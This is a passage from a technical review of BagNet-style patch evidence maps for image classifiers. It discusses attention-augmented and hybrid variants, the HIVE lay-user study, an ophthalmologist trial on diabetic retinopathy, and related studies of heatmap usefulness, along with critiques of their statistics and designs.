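| ResNet-50 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.899 |
| ResNet-50 with attention | 0.854 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.906 |
| Swin transformer | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.914 |

Adding attention to BagNet hardly changed its accuracy on retinopathy but raised it by 2.3 points on macular degeneration, where a wider view should matter more. It also increased the number of weights from 16 million to 63 million, so the wider context may not explain the whole gain. The paper says its ResNet version has the highest kappa on macular degeneration, but its table lists a higher value for Swin.

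The map still adds up to the logit, but each cell now depends on a larger part of the image. If the positions are 8 pixels apart, as is usual for BagNet-33, a window 10 positions wide spans 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels, and the half-resolution copy reaches further. The network can therefore relate a red dot and a blue dot in the same window. It would probably still add the contributions of dots on opposite sides of a 512-pixel photograph separately.

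The researchers tested localisation on 81 retinal photographs with marked lesions, counting how many positive squares, each 33 pixels wide, contained a lesion. They plot the results without giving numbers, but report that the BagNet with attention and the L1 penalty was considerably more precise than every other model, including the plain BagNet. They credit the attention, but the plain BagNet apparently had no L1 penalty, and in the earlier retinopathy study adding that penalty alone had made the map far more precise.

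### Where a combined score lands

Suppose an attention layer has found both a red and a blue dot, and the map must contain a total score of 10 for "both colours". The network can put the 10 on the red dot, on the blue dot or on the blank area between them. All three placements give the same logit and the same L1 penalty, so training doesn't favour any of them. Once units exchange information, the map shows where the network placed a score, but the evidence for it may have come from elsewhere.

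A transformer can classify images well even when a map of its patch scores highlights the background. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each network's own classifier to its individual image patches. They measured the share of photographs in which patches on the object scored higher for the object's class, on average, than patches in the background. Among models that all classified well, the share was 98.4% for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but 6.4% for one of the same design trained with a different optimiser. In the DeiT family, it was 92.2% for the base model and 1.4% for a smaller one.

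Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can carry out the best possible rule for a simple task in infinitely many ways. Some give higher scores to the object and others to the background.

Most of the networks in the study classify from a separate class token, so their patch scores don't contribute to the prediction, unlike the cells of an evidence map. DINOv2 comes closer because its classifier also receives the average of the patch tokens. Its eight versions ranged from 41.1% to 97.9%, so feeding the patches into the classifier doesn't reliably put the scores on the object. This matters for newer designs. For medical images, *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) proposes dropping the class token and aggregating the last layer's patch embeddings directly, but ordinary self-attention will already have mixed information from the whole image into those embeddings.

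### A local branch beside a global one

Another approach is to leave the BagNet intact and run an ordinary network alongside it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues combined a BagNet-33 with a ResNet-50 for distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases. At each position, an attention gate compares the two networks' features and multiplies the BagNet's by a number between 0 and 1, which suppresses positions that seem irrelevant in context. The final classifier receives the features of both networks and the gated features.

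The researchers trained the model on 1,371 muscle scans and, separately, on a public set of breast ultrasound images. The table also shows how much of each map's total weight lay inside an expert's outline of the disease, though only five muscle scans had outlines.

| Branch | Muscle, accuracy | Muscle, weight inside outline | Ultrasound, accuracy | Ultrasound, weight inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
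| ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 0.094 | 81.8% | 0.075 |
| BagNet-33 | 85.0% | 0.143 | 66.0% | 0.066 |
| Combined with the gate | 94.8% | 0.298 | 82.8% | 0.114 |

The BagNet branch was much less accurate than the ResNet, so small patches seem to suit these images badly. The combined model's lead over ResNet-50 was small compared with the variation between the five cross-validation rounds (a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points on the muscle scans).

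Neither of BagNet's guarantees holds for the combined prediction. The gate's multipliers depend on the whole image, and the ResNet contributes evidence that can't be assigned to individual patches. The displayed map shows gated features instead of patch logits, so its values don't add up to the score. In a deletion test, the researchers blurred the most highlighted pixels first, then started over with the least highlighted first. They scored the difference in the model's confidence between the two orders from −1 to 1, where 0 means the order made no difference. The combined model scored 0.002 on the muscle scans and 0.081 on the ultrasound images, so the map was a poor guide to what the model used.

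Seven radiologists then judged the maps for the five outlined muscle scans. A few found individual maps "fairly useful", and one map helped tell healthy muscle from diseased muscle. But they complained of highlights outside the muscle and maps that were "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, although it was right on almost 95% of scans.

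By one measure, the maps did better than most of these radiologists. The researchers took as many of a map's top pixels as the senior radiologist's outline contained and calculated the share that fell inside the outline. The maps averaged 0.39, and only two of the seven radiologists scored higher. But this measure gives a low score to anyone who marks only a small area, even if they mark it correctly. One radiologist scored 0.25 even though 97% of the area they marked lay inside the outline.

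The radiologists' distrust shows that adding a BagNet to a larger model doesn't make that model as transparent as a BagNet. It is not evidence against exact evidence maps, because the radiologists never saw one.

### Choosing a few patches in sequence

*Saccader*, an older design by Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), uses the whole image only to choose which patches to use. It builds on a BagNet with patches 77 pixels wide, which offers 361 possible positions in an ImageNet picture. A second network with a much wider view selects positions one after another, and the model averages the logits of the selected patches, normally six. The researchers first trained the second network to select patches in order of their highest logit, then rewarded it whenever the final answer was right.

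On a sample of 3,906 ImageNet images, Saccader's top-1 accuracy was 70.1%. The underlying BagNet, which averages all 361 patches, reached 72.0%, and a ResNet-50 reached 76.7%. The wider view therefore shortened the explanation but did not make the model more accurate. A larger version reached 75.0% top-1 and 91.2% top-5 accuracy by passing the selected patches to a stronger network called NASNet. Its six patches overlapped heavily, so they covered only 29% of the image.

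Elsayed and colleagues had no expert outlines to compare with the selected patches, so they blacked out those patches and gave the images to a separate ResNet-50. This reduced its accuracy more than hiding patches chosen by other methods. One of those methods took the patches with the highest logits, which tended to cluster around a few features.

The logit for each selected 77-pixel patch still depends only on that patch, and the logits still average exactly to the prediction. But the network that selects the patches takes the entire image as input. It could select the red dot when there is a blue dot elsewhere, and blank background otherwise. The model would then solve the two-dot task, but its explanation would show the red dot and not the blue one. Elsayed and colleagues accept that the selection "remains difficult to interpret" for this reason.

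## Studies with lay participants

An exact map is useful only if people can draw the right conclusion from it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether lay participants could do this with maps from BagNet and other models. When BagNet's prediction was correct, participants could pick it out from four maps only about half the time, although the maps contained the answer.

### How HIVE tested the maps

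HIVE stands for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total. Each study combined one type of explanation with one task. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

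Two of the explanations were heatmaps, from BagNet-33 and Grad-CAM applied to a ResNet-50. The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compares an image with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree. The images were ImageNet photographs and photographs of the 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues had used for ProtoPNet. BagNet-33 classified 74.2% of the birds and 66.7% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.0% and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

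The researchers hid the class names because a participant could otherwise recognise a bus in the photograph, choose "bus" and ignore the map. Participants read a short description of the method, saw one correct and one incorrect prediction as examples, and then did one of two tasks.

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the map for the predicted class and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Each participant judged ten photographs, five of which the network had misclassified.

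In the distinction task, participants saw maps for four classes side by side and chose the one for the correct class. The four classes were the network's highest-scoring ones if it had classified the photograph correctly, and otherwise its top three plus the correct class. For BagNet and Grad-CAM, participants also said which of the four classes they thought the network had predicted, which the researchers call output prediction. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on both questions.

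### Trust in wrong predictions

The table shows how often participants in the agreement task thought that a prediction was correct.

| Predictions | Birds, BagNet | Birds, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, BagNet | ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% | 70.8% |
| Wrong | 57.6% | 67.2% | 64.4% | 55.2% |

In every study, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. But they had no comparison group without maps, so the results don't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. People may expect a computer to be right most of the time, as BagNet is on both kinds of image.

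The gap between the two rows is a better measure of a map's value. For BagNet, the gap was 18.0 percentage points on birds but only 1.6 on ImageNet, where participants could barely tell from the maps whether the prediction was right. For Grad-CAM, it was 5.2 points on birds and 15.6 on ImageNet, so neither method was consistently better.

The colour scaling may have contributed to BagNet's poor result. According to its supplementary material, *HIVE* used Brendel and Bethge's code for the maps in the agreement task. This code scales each map separately and clips the highest 1% of values. If every patch logit in one map is half the matching logit in another, the two maps look identical, even though the first class has only half the score. Participants therefore could not see the total evidence for each class, which a BagNet map is supposed to show exactly.

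In another version of the task, participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted class. With BagNet, the gap between the rows grew to 28.0 points on birds and 20.0 on ImageNet. Knowing what the class looked like evidently helped a lot, but participants could have compared the photographs without using the map. Even with the examples, they still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

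### Choosing between four maps

The next table shows the share of correct answers to the two questions in the distinction task.

| Question | Network was | Birds, BagNet | Birds, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, BagNet | ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | right | 45.6% | 71.2% | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Which class is correct? | wrong | 32.0% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| Which did the network predict? | right | 50.4% | 69.2% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
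| Which did the network predict? | wrong | 30.0% | 53.6% | 34.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers put the four maps on a common scale, so a deeper red meant stronger evidence in any of them. Participants had to find the map with the most red and the least blue, since blue marks evidence against a class. HIVE describes BagNet as adding up the patch scores, whereas Brendel and Bethge average them, but both methods rank the classes the same way. Anyone who added up each map correctly would therefore always identify the class the network had predicted. Participants identified it about half the time when the network was right and about a third of the time when it was wrong. For wrongly classified birds, their accuracy of 30.0% is too close to the 25% expected by chance to rule out guessing in a study of this size.

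When the network is right, the two questions have the same answer, so the first and third rows both measure how well people can read the maps. When it is wrong, reading the maps well can lower the score on the first question, because a person who finds the network's choice and trusts it will pick the wrong class. This may be why Grad-CAM users did no better than chance at finding the correct class for misclassified birds, although more than half of their answers identified the network's choice.

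BagNet's disadvantage was large on birds. On ImageNet, participants using Grad-CAM were better than those using BagNet's maps at finding the correct class when the network was right, but the two groups were about equally good at identifying the network's prediction.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet studies with the correct label shown above each photograph, since some photographs contain several objects. The label did not help participants. With BagNet, they found the correct class in 34.8% of correctly classified photographs when the label was shown and 38.4% when it was not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

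When the model had classified a bird correctly, ProtoPNet users chose the correct class 54.5% of the time and ProtoTree users 33.8%. These figures are harder to compare with the heatmap results because the ProtoPNet study used only four photographs per person, and ProtoTree users had to make the last two decisions in the tree themselves instead of comparing four finished explanations.

### Why people could not read off the answer

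Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look alike. This is plausible because these classes often share evidence, such as the grey fur of huskies and malamutes, and the few patches that distinguish them are hard to find.

Measurements of the Grad-CAM maps support this idea. When ResNet-50 classified an ImageNet photograph correctly, the brightest point of the map lay on the object 95% of the time for the predicted class and 93% of the time for the runner-up. On birds the figures were 92% and 74%. The two maps differed more on birds, and Grad-CAM users were also much better at choosing between them. The researchers did not publish the same measurements for BagNet.

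Even if two maps look different, a person may not be able to tell which contains more evidence. In an example from Brendel and Bethge, an underwater photograph gets a logit of 24 for "scuba diver", 21 for "wreck", 21 for "coral reef" and 20 for "loggerhead" (a turtle). The softmax turns these into probabilities of 89%, 4%, 4% and 1%. A lead of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, but the average value in the scuba diver map is only about one seventh higher than in the wreck map, so colours on a linear scale change only slightly. To notice this difference by eye, a person would have to average 576 overlapping patch scores in each map, many of which differ from one another by much more than 3.

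Grad-CAM maps are easier to add up by eye because ResNet-50's 49 cells appear as a few smooth blobs, with no blue to subtract from the red. On this network, a Grad-CAM map is also close to a class activation map, so its overall brightness roughly follows the logit. These properties could explain the better results on birds, but not why the advantage in output prediction nearly disappeared on ImageNet.

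Participants did not always realise how badly they were reading the maps. One felt confident about judging the amounts of positive and negative evidence and was surprised to score little better than guessing. The supplement does not record which explanation this person saw, but the comment fits BagNet's red and blue maps.

Some of these problems have simple fixes. The software could print the average beside each map, so that everyone would know which class the network had predicted. It could also subtract the second-ranked class's map from the top-ranked class's map and show only the difference. HIVE tested neither fix. Even with the averages printed, people would still have to judge the evidence itself to decide whether the prediction was right.

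### What a small patch means to a person

A person can predict the model's output by adding up patch scores without recognising anything in the patches, but usually needs to recognise something in them to judge whether the prediction is correct. Experiments on the smallest recognisable pieces of an image suggest that recognition may be difficult with patches as small as BagNet's.

In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cut ten greyscale pictures of objects into smaller and smaller pieces. For each recognisable piece, they made five reduced versions by cropping it slightly or lowering its resolution, and showed these to new participants. They stopped when at least half of the viewers recognised a piece but fewer than half recognised each of its five reduced versions, and called such a piece a minimal recognisable configuration. About 14,000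 people took part, and each saw only one piece of each picture, so nobody could recognise a piece from having seen a larger one.

On average, the share of people who recognised the object was 57 percentage points lower for the least recognised of the five reduced versions than for the minimal piece. People can therefore recognise an object from a small piece, but only if it contains exactly the right details. BagNet's patches lie at fixed positions, so many of them will cut off a detail that a person needs.

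Funke and colleagues ran a similar search with BagNet-33 in place of people. They repeatedly cropped the picture or lowered its resolution, keeping the version that BagNet recognised best, until BagNet's probability for the correct class fell below 50% for every version. The drop was even sharper than for people, averaging 99 percentage points for Ullman and colleagues' pictures. BagNet therefore also has minimal pieces, but they differ from the ones people need. Funke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people did poorly on pieces that a search with a neural network had selected.

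People can sometimes make sense of the parts of an image that matter to a network, though. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), people classified image segments that reflected either human attention or the output of two post-hoc methods. Their results agreed closely with a neural network's on the post-hoc segments but differed strikingly on the human-attention segments. Many of the patches in Brendel and Bethge's galleries, such as flamingo beaks, are also easy for people to interpret.

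HIVE's participants saw the patches as coloured areas on a complete photograph, where a beak is easy to recognise. They would have had difficulty telling what the network had responded to in each area and whether it was a good reason for the prediction. None of these studies compared how well people understand BagNet's highest-scoring patches with how well they judge its predictions, so it is unclear how much the small patches contributed to the poor results.

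### How far the HIVE results apply

Kim, Meister and colleagues acknowledge that fifty people per study is a fairly small sample and that the tasks are far from real uses of these explanations. They suggest, for example, asking bird experts which method they would choose for identifying species.

Hiding the class names also removed one of the main ways a BagNet map can reveal an error. For the cleaver that BagNet-33 labelled "Granny Smith", a map without the name would show only that something in the cucumber counted as evidence for an unknown class. The researchers had good reason to hide the names, because participants might otherwise have ignored the maps, but most people who use a classifier see its answer.

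The participants also had little time to learn, as a BagNet session lasted 6.6 minutes on average, including the introduction. By contrast, Funke and colleagues knew the two classes when they used BagNet's maps to find the unintended cue in their closed-contour images. HIVE did not test whether maps help a researcher find a pattern across many images.

Another weakness of the comparison with Grad-CAM is that the two methods explained different networks. These networks make different mistakes, so some of the difference in scores may come from the networks rather than the maps. This matters most for the rows about wrong predictions, since confusion between two very similar birds is harder to spot than confusion between a gull and a sparrow.

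### A more favourable result with sketches

An earlier study, *Evaluating CNN interpretability on sketch classification* (2019), had reached a more positive conclusion. Theodorus, Nauta and Seifert trained BagNet to recognise objects in human sketches, which have little colour and no texture. They compared its maps with class activation maps from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, using their own "heatmap interpretability score". By this score, BagNet was by far the most interpretable network.

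*Deep learning for studying drawing behavior* (Beltzung, Pelé and colleagues, 2023) describes the study in more detail. In its examples, the maps of ResNet and DenseNet score low because their most active points are scattered over the drawing. Those of VGG and BagNet form clusters on parts of the object, even though VGG's receptive field is much wider than BagNet's. A map with clustered points is probably easier to look at, but it is not necessarily faithful or helpful for making decisions.

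The researchers also used a questionnaire to show people one sketch from each category with its heatmap and ask which parts of the object the map highlighted. The answers suggested that the network did not use the same features as people. For swords and knives, it concentrated on the tip, whereas people also considered the handle and the shape of the blade.

These results are compatible with HIVE's, because naming the part under a highlight is much easier than judging which of four maps contains the most evidence. The questionnaire also used only sketches that the network had classified correctly, so it could not show whether the maps help people notice errors. It does suggest that people can learn something true about the network from its maps, for example that the network ignores the handle of a sword.

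Researchers still often study explanations by asking people what they see in them. *SketchXplain* (2026), which uses sketches to explain the decisions of image classifiers, includes interviews with 15 people about what seemed important in an explanation and how they would use it. Such interviews can suggest uses for an explanation, but testing whether it improves decisions requires a task with right and wrong answers.

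### Do people have the same trouble with ordinary networks?

Heatmaps for ordinary networks have also given people little help. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 320 lay participants judged whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was correct. Unlike HIVE's participants, they saw the class name, along with the network's confidence. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they were right 84.8% of the time without a heatmap and up to 88.8% of the time with one.

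The gain may have had little to do with explaining the network. One of the three kinds of heatmap came from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. When the test also included images the researchers had altered to fool the network, people shown these maps scored 72.1%, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% without a map. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people scored 61.7% without a map and 60.6% with Grad-CAM.

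These maps may have failed because they were poor explanations. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested what much better maps could achieve, using "oracle" maps drawn according to simple rules that were meant to point people to the right answer. Its 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, so they might be expected to read heatmaps better than HIVE's participants.

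In the first task, people had to say which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled images and in effect detected cars, vans and trucks. If a network reported a bus or train, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the image contained one. If it reported neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one's map was brighter. The difference between the two maps therefore always indicated the correct answer.

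Participants studied 32 examples and then answered questions about 12 new images. Those without maps were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those with oracle maps throughout and 66.7% for those with Grad-CAM maps. None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant.

With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of eight points. The stronger evidence is that people with oracle maps fell far short of 100%. Every pair of maps contained the answer, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 85%. As with BagNet, people could not reliably find the answer in the maps. Unlike HIVE's participants, who had read how BagNet works, those in the oracle study had to work out the rules from examples, and their interpretations varied widely.

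In the second task, people predicted whether a network would change its answer after part of an image was blurred. The oracle maps gave only general guidance here. Accuracy was 56.9% without maps and 68.1% with oracle maps, a difference that was again not significant.

The maps also seemed to distract people from a simple pattern. If the network had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern when describing the network, but only one in eight of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, another post-hoc method, did. Maps were more helpful for describing the networks in the first task, where 42% of people with oracle maps noticed that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without maps. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that a map can improve someone's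 general understanding of a network without improving their decisions about single images.

People also had trouble with maps from ordinary networks, and even with maps designed to reveal the answer, so the difficulty is not specific to networks with small receptive fields. BagNet's maps add complications, particularly their many small patches and their mix of positive and negative evidence.

### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

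At the end of each HIVE study, participants learned their scores and then stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead of the one with explanations. On average across all the studies, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkouts, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

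ResNet-50 was 9.4 points more accurate than BagNet-33 on ImageNet and 6.8 points more accurate on birds. In every BagNet study, participants on average demanded a larger lead than this for high-risk uses. The average ranged from 11.2 to 17.6 points on ImageNet and from 8.4 to 12.3 on birds. Going by these answers, the average participant would prefer BagNet to ResNet-50 in a self-driving car.

Individual answers varied widely. Some participants said they would accept any model that was even 1% more accurate. Others wanted explanations most when the stakes were high, so that they could question the model if it was wrong. Yet the people who had compared BagNet's ImageNet maps found the correct class for only 26.0% of the photographs BagNet misclassified, about the same as guessing. After seeing their scores, they still rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, where 3 meant "fair" and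 4 meant "good".

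## A study with ophthalmologists

Kim and colleagues had called for studies with experts, and Djoumessi and colleagues ran one with their sparse BagNet. Six ophthalmologists screened photographs for diabetic retinopathy with and without the network's help, and they were more accurate and faster with it. Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the network's prediction, but they were faster only when they also saw an explanation.

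### How the study worked

The ophthalmologists had 4 to 17 years of experience, with a median of 9. For each photograph, they decided whether the eye had retinopathy, however mild, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first condition, they saw only the photograph, which they could magnify. In the second, they also saw the network's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. In the third, the software also drew boxes around up to 12 high-evidence patches, as in the localisation test. The researchers warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain only healthy tissue.

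Each condition used 60 photographs from the network's test set: 20 of healthy eyes, 20 of mild disease and 20 of moderate disease. In each group of 20, the researchers included 15 photographs that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. The network's accuracy on these photographs was therefore 75%, compared with 90.6% on the full test set. The six readers gave 360 answers per condition.

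### What the prediction added and what the boxes added

The accuracies for moderate disease in this table follow from the published figures for all images and for the other two groups.

| Measure | Photograph only | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Accuracy, healthy | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |
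| Accuracy, moderate disease | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Seconds per image, all images | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Seconds, healthy | 15.8 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Seconds, mild disease | 15.2 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| Seconds, moderate disease | 13.8 | 11.7 | 10.1 |

The prediction raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points (p = 0.0001). The boxes added another 2.8 points, or ten more correct answers out of 360. Even if all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

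The boxes seemed to help most with mild disease, where readers gave 88 correct answers out of 120 with the boxes and 74 with the prediction alone. Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise that only the condition with boxes was significantly better than the photograph alone (p = 0.0003, against p = 0.096 for the prediction alone). But the effect of the boxes is the difference between the prediction with boxes and the prediction alone, which was not significant (p = 0.13). A gain of 12 points would matter in a clinic if it were real, but the researchers did not calculate how many readers and images they needed to detect it.

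The network was right on 75% of the mild cases. The ophthalmologists did slightly worse when they saw its prediction with boxes, and far worse when they saw the prediction alone. Without the boxes, they must often have overruled the network when it had correctly detected mild disease. The boxes may have helped by marking a tiny lesion that they would otherwise have missed.

The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger. The prediction alone saved no time overall, but adding the boxes cut the time per image by about a quarter (p < 0.0001). The reduction was significant for healthy eyes and mild disease, but not for moderate disease (p = 0.17). Without boxes, a reader given a prediction has to search the whole retina instead of checking a few places. This would explain why readers took longest when they had only the prediction and the disease was mild. The study did not track where readers looked,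 so it cannot confirm this explanation.

Confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6 in the three conditions.

Two of the published numbers look like mistakes. The introduction gives a 17.5% improvement in accuracy for mild disease, but the gain for mild disease is 25 points, and 17.5 points is the gain over all images. The results section gives p = 0.180 for the time saved on mild disease between the first and third conditions, although a figure caption calls this effect significant. The confidence intervals imply a value near 0.018, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

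### Would the gain carry over to ordinary screening?

Two thirds of the photographs in the study showed disease, compared with about a quarter of the full test set. This difference affects overall accuracy because the boxes raised accuracy on diseased eyes from 71.7% to 77.1% but lowered it on healthy eyes from 84.2% to 81.7%. Neither change is firmly established, but if both are real and only a quarter of patients had the disease, overall accuracy would be about 81% with or without the boxes. This estimate is rough because ordinary screening would also include severe cases and fewer images that the network gets wrong.

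Without help, the ophthalmologists labelled 43% of the healthy eyes as diseased. They may have expected more disease than usual, and the network had also classified a quarter of these photographs as diseased. The reference labels are also open to question, because the two clinicians who reviewed the network's confident false alarms sometimes disagreed about whether a single microaneurysm was enough for a diagnosis. The network was trained on labels from the same collection, so the ophthalmologists may have learned from its predictions how that collection's graders treat borderline eyes. Part of the improvement could therefore be better agreement with those graders rather than better diagnosis.

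### When the network was wrong

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that, in contrast to earlier studies of decision support, the network's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. They found no significant change in accuracy on the photographs that the network had misclassified. But each condition included only 15 such photographs, which gave 90 answers. If wrong predictions had lowered accuracy on these photographs from 50% to 35%, the study would more likely than not have missed the drop after correcting for multiple comparisons.

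Other doctors have been easier to mislead. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed chest X-rays with several kinds of explanation to 33 participants, mostly physicians and some medical students. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Djoumessi and colleagues report that the boxes improved accuracy over the prediction alone for photographs that the network had classified correctly (p < 0.0001). This does not fit their other results. The boxes produced only ten more correct answers in total and made almost no difference where the network was wrong, so the gain where it was right must have been about ten answers out of 270. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

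### The order of the conditions and the statistics

The researchers number the conditions tasks 1, 2 and 3 but do not state whether every reader did them in that order, how much time passed between them, or whether the same photographs appeared more than once. If the boxes always came last, practice could explain some of the gain in speed. Readers who saw the same photographs again might also have remembered them. If each condition had its own photographs, one set may have been easier than another.

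*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment, in which ten ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs faster with practice in every condition. In the BagNet study, however, readers were no faster in the second condition than in the first. A steady effect of practice should have made them faster, unless the time needed to consider the prediction cancelled it out.

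Other studies have used designs that handle this problem better. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) tested its pathology system, LitePath, in a randomised crossover study with a four-week gap between the two periods. One group of readers worked first unaided and then with assistance. In a crossover, another group does the reverse, so practice does not always favour the same condition. *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of guidance for eye scans, gave trainee ophthalmologists a block of scans without heatmaps, a block with them, and another without. If readers slow down again in the last block, practice cannot explain their speed in the middle one. If they stay fast, their speed may come from practice or from having learned from the heatmaps where to look.

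Three of the six readers in the BagNet study co-wrote the paper. They had marked the lesions that the team used to test the network's maps, so they probably knew better than most ophthalmologists what the boxes tend to contain. They also had an interest in the result. The paper has no separate results for the other three readers.

The statistical analysis treats the 360 answers in each condition as independent. Its confidence interval for unaided accuracy, 0.560 to 0.660, matches what 360 independent answers would give. But there were only 60 photographs, and readers tend to fail on the same difficult ones. In the extreme case where all six readers always gave the same answer, each condition would contain only 60 independent answers. The intervals would then be √6 (about 2.4) times as wide, and even the 14.7-point gain from the prediction would not be significant. On the other hand, every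 reader took part in all three conditions, so comparing each reader's results across conditions could have made the study more sensitive. A model with separate terms for readers and photographs would have dealt with both issues.

### Would any heatmap have done as well?

None of the three conditions used randomly placed boxes or boxes from a post-hoc method. The study therefore can't show whether readers benefited from BagNet's small patches or would have worked just as fast with boxes from Guided Backpropagation.

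The experiment by Sayres and colleagues is the closest comparison. It used 1,796 photographs and the same three levels of help, but the explanation was a heatmap from Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method. Readers assigned one of five grades of disease. Compared with no assistance, the prediction and heatmap together improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) and reduced accuracy for patients without it (p = 0.006). In most cases, the heatmap gave no benefit beyond the prediction alone.

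An earlier summary of the experiment, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), covers nine readers and slightly more photographs. It reports that readers' accuracy on diseased eyes was 47.5% without help, 56.9% with the prediction, and 61.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The heatmap helped most when the network's prediction for a diseased eye was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, or when the eye had signs of advanced disease that readers often missed, such as laser scars.

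These accuracy results resemble those for BagNet. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the explanation added a smaller gain on diseased eyes. However, assistance made readers slower in the earlier experiment and faster with BagNet. BagNet's exact map may explain the difference, but so may the simpler yes-or-no question or the use of boxes instead of a heatmap.

Post-hoc maps can also accompany faster reading. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their reading time fell by about 25%, almost the same reduction as with the BagNet boxes. However, they had already seen every image before using the heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have contributed little to the reduction.

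### Why the ophthalmologists did better than lay participants

HIVE's lay participants often failed to find the right answer in BagNet's maps, and the boxes did not significantly improve the ophthalmologists' accuracy either. The main difference is that the boxes appeared to save the ophthalmologists time, an effect HIVE did not test.

The difference in display could explain much of this. HIVE's participants had to compare four full maps in red and blue. The ophthalmologists saw at most 12 of about 3,600 patches, and the software showed them the prediction. They saw no negative evidence and had no colours to add up. They therefore never used the map's exact sum, only the guarantee that the evidence behind each box lay inside it.

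Doctors also seem to prefer boxes. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, boxes scored 3.67 out of 5 for understandability and 3.36 for speed, while heatmaps scored 2.73 and 2.06. An X-ray with no explanation scored 2.64 for speed, so participants thought a heatmap would slow them down. The speed ratings are opinions rather than measured times, and the sample explanations came from different sources, so participants were not comparing two displays of the same evidence.

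A single patch could also be more informative to the ophthalmologists than to HIVE's participants, who classified birds. A microaneurysm fits easily inside a 33-pixel box, and one convincing lesion may be enough to answer "disease", whereas a patch of grey feathers could belong to many species. HIVE's participants did not know the class names, so they could not check whether a highlighted feature was a good reason for the label.

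Ophthalmologists can make that check because they know what the lesions look like. A lay person would see only a red dot in a box around a microaneurysm. Experience may also help a reader reject false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance raised inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 0.69 to 1.00, but their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The most experienced readers kept a high specificity.

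Expertise alone is not enough, though, since the seven radiologists who judged the combined BagNet and ResNet maps of muscle scans found them too broad to trust. The ophthalmologist study and HIVE differ in readers, task, display and images, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Showing the same ophthalmologists boxes in one condition and full colour maps in another would at least isolate the effect of the display.

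### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated this experiment with a patch-based model, and few studies have tested how other kinds of explanation affect doctors' decisions. Of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, two showed explanations to clinical users, and none tested whether the explanations influenced decisions.

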